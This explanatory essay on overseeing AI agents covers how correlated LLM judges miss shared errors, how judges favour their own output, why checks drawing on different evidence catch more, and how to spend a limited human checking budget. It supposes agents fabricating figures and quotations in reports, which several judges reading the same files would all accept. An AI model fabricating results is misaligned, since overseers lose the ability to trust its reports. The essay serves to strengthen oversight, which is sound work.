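Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of six leading models was worth 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five smaller open models raised this to 3.8. The larger panel's majority verdicts were right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the six alone, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3 percent of the time.

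*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models on a task similar to checking a citation: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli chose many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these errors are debatable. But even on sentences where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges.

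These results show that a majority vote among models is weak evidence that a claim is true, but a second model may still help find errors. In Song's experiment, the mixed pair found 85 errors, while two sessions of the same Claude model found 64. The mixed pair missed 65 errors, not many more than the 54 or so that independent reviewers with the same individual success rates would have missed. However, two sessions of GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total by only two errors.

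Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a larger gain from combining reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93.

Litvak counted an error if any reviewer caught it, whereas a majority vote misses an error that only one reviewer notices. The difference can be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions and the best single model on 91 percent, but at least one model was right on 98 percent. An overseer should investigate anything a reliable checker flags, even if the others disagree.

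This takes more work because every extra checker adds false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. When Song's reviewers checked analyses of 12 news articles, only about one flag in seven matched a known error, though some of the others may have marked real errors that nobody had listed.

### Judges that favour their own output

Another problem with using a model to check its own work is self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. *UDA* (2025) had various models judge the same answers and compared each model's ratings of its own answers with the other judges' ratings of them. The bias ranged from −38 percent, for a model that underrated its own answers, to +90 percent.

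A model may rate its own work highly because it is biased or because the work is good. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that separates bias from quality by using tasks with verifiable answers. Without such answers, a result like GPT-6 Astra's high marks for its own papers in *Into the Unknown* is hard to interpret.

A judge can also be too generous without favouritism. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own, so a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. Similarly, a model that checks a reference from memory may find it plausible for the same reasons that another model invented it. The risk is smaller if the model has to find the reference in a publisher's database.

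A new session may help a model judge its own work, but the evidence is mixed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study of 14 open models, which missed 64.5 percent of their own errors when checking their work but caught the same errors when they came from outside. In Song's experiment, however, Claude did only slightly better in a new session than in the session where it wrote the text, and the difference could have been due to chance.

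### Different evidence

People also share mistakes, though apparently fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three AI models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

In the famous cases of fabrication, it probably mattered that people had different evidence. When Jayson Blair pretended to have visited Juanita Anguiano, Macarena Hernández remembered the furniture still in its box, *The New York Times* had his expense reports, and Anguiano knew that she had never met him. Human checks often failed when they relied on the same evidence. *Rolling Stone*'s fact-checker thought that the University of Virginia had confirmed Jackie's story, but the university had also heard it from Jackie.

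Five LLM judges that read the same report and the same files may all accept a number that an agent invented and typed into a result file, even if different companies built the judges. An overseer can catch more with three checks that use different evidence, such as a search of a publisher's database, a comparison with a log that the agent can't edit, and a phone call to Ruth Hallam.

Litvak's results suggest another reason to check more than the text. For all seven errors that no reviewer caught, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The library report's missing fifth branch is also an omission. An eighth or ninth AI reviewer might not catch it, but someone with the raw visitor counts could notice it immediately.

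Checks that use the same files can still complement each other if they work differently. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked numbers with a number-matching program and an LLM verifier. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable.

Adding a person also helps. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of the same papers mostly criticised different paragraphs. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts to pick out relevant studies, two by people and seven by language models. Seven of the 316 relevant studies were picked out in only one attempt, always a human one.

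### Dividing a checking budget

Agents can produce more claims than people can check, and passing a fixed number of spot checks is weaker evidence that a report is sound when the report is longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) works through a case in which half of all reports are sound and the others contain two false claims each. A checker picks five claims at random from each report and always recognises a false one. A report with two false claims passes 22 percent of the time if it has ten claims in total, and 88 percent of the time if it has 80.

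If *p* is the share of reports that are sound and *q* is the chance that a bad report passes, the chance that a report is sound after it has passed is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

This is 82 percent for the ten-claim reports but 53 percent for the 80-claim reports, hardly better than before the check. To be 90 percent sure of a passing report, the checker would have to examine seven of the ten claims, or 53 of the 80. An overseer who can't check that many can ask agents for shorter reports.

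Checkers should start with the claims that would do the most harm if false. Suppose a quotation has a 10 percent chance of being invented and could lead the city to waste £50,000, while a background figure has a 40 percent chance of being wrong but would waste only £500. The expected losses are £5,000 and £200, so the quotation should be checked first unless it takes more than 25 times as long to check.

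Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also considered how easily a reviewer could correct each answer. The reviewer had time to check 144 of 720 answers, half of which were wrong. Ranking answers only by how likely they were to be wrong gave the reviewer about 43 easily corrected errors. Ranking them by likelihood of error, harm and ease of correction raised this to about 102. But the errors the combined ranking left unreviewed were more serious overall, and they included every answer that exaggerated the scope of a finding. A city can withhold a claim it can't correct, so it should usually give more weight to harm than to ease of correction.

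Reviewing only the answers a model seems unsure about is a poor way to catch confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested several such methods on financial questions. When reviewers could see 20 percent of the answers, these methods caught 7 to 25 percent of the confident errors, while choosing answers at random would have caught about 20 percent.

An overseer may not know beforehand which kinds of claims an agent gets wrong. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies how a firm in this position can adjust its human checks as it learns more. For example, a city could start by checking 20 interview quotations, 20 references and 20 calculated figures. If five of the quotations are false and the references and figures are all correct, it should move most of its checks to quotations but keep checking a few of the others in case the agent changes.

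Automatic checks can help people find many more fabrications in the same amount of time. Suppose the city's staff can look up 500 of the 10,000 claims each month. If they choose claims at random, they will find about 10 of the 200 fabrications. If they choose from the 610 claims that check A flagged, they will find about 98.

But then they will never learn what A misses. If they instead look up 400 flagged claims and 100 random unflagged ones, they will find about 19 fewer fabrications each month, and the 100 unflagged claims will usually contain one or none. But after ten months they will have examined 1,000 unflagged claims. If eight of these were fabrications, A is probably missing about 75 a month, though the true number could be anywhere from 30 to 150. This estimate only requires that staff recognise a fabrication when they look one up, whereas Pólya's formula requires two independent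 checks.
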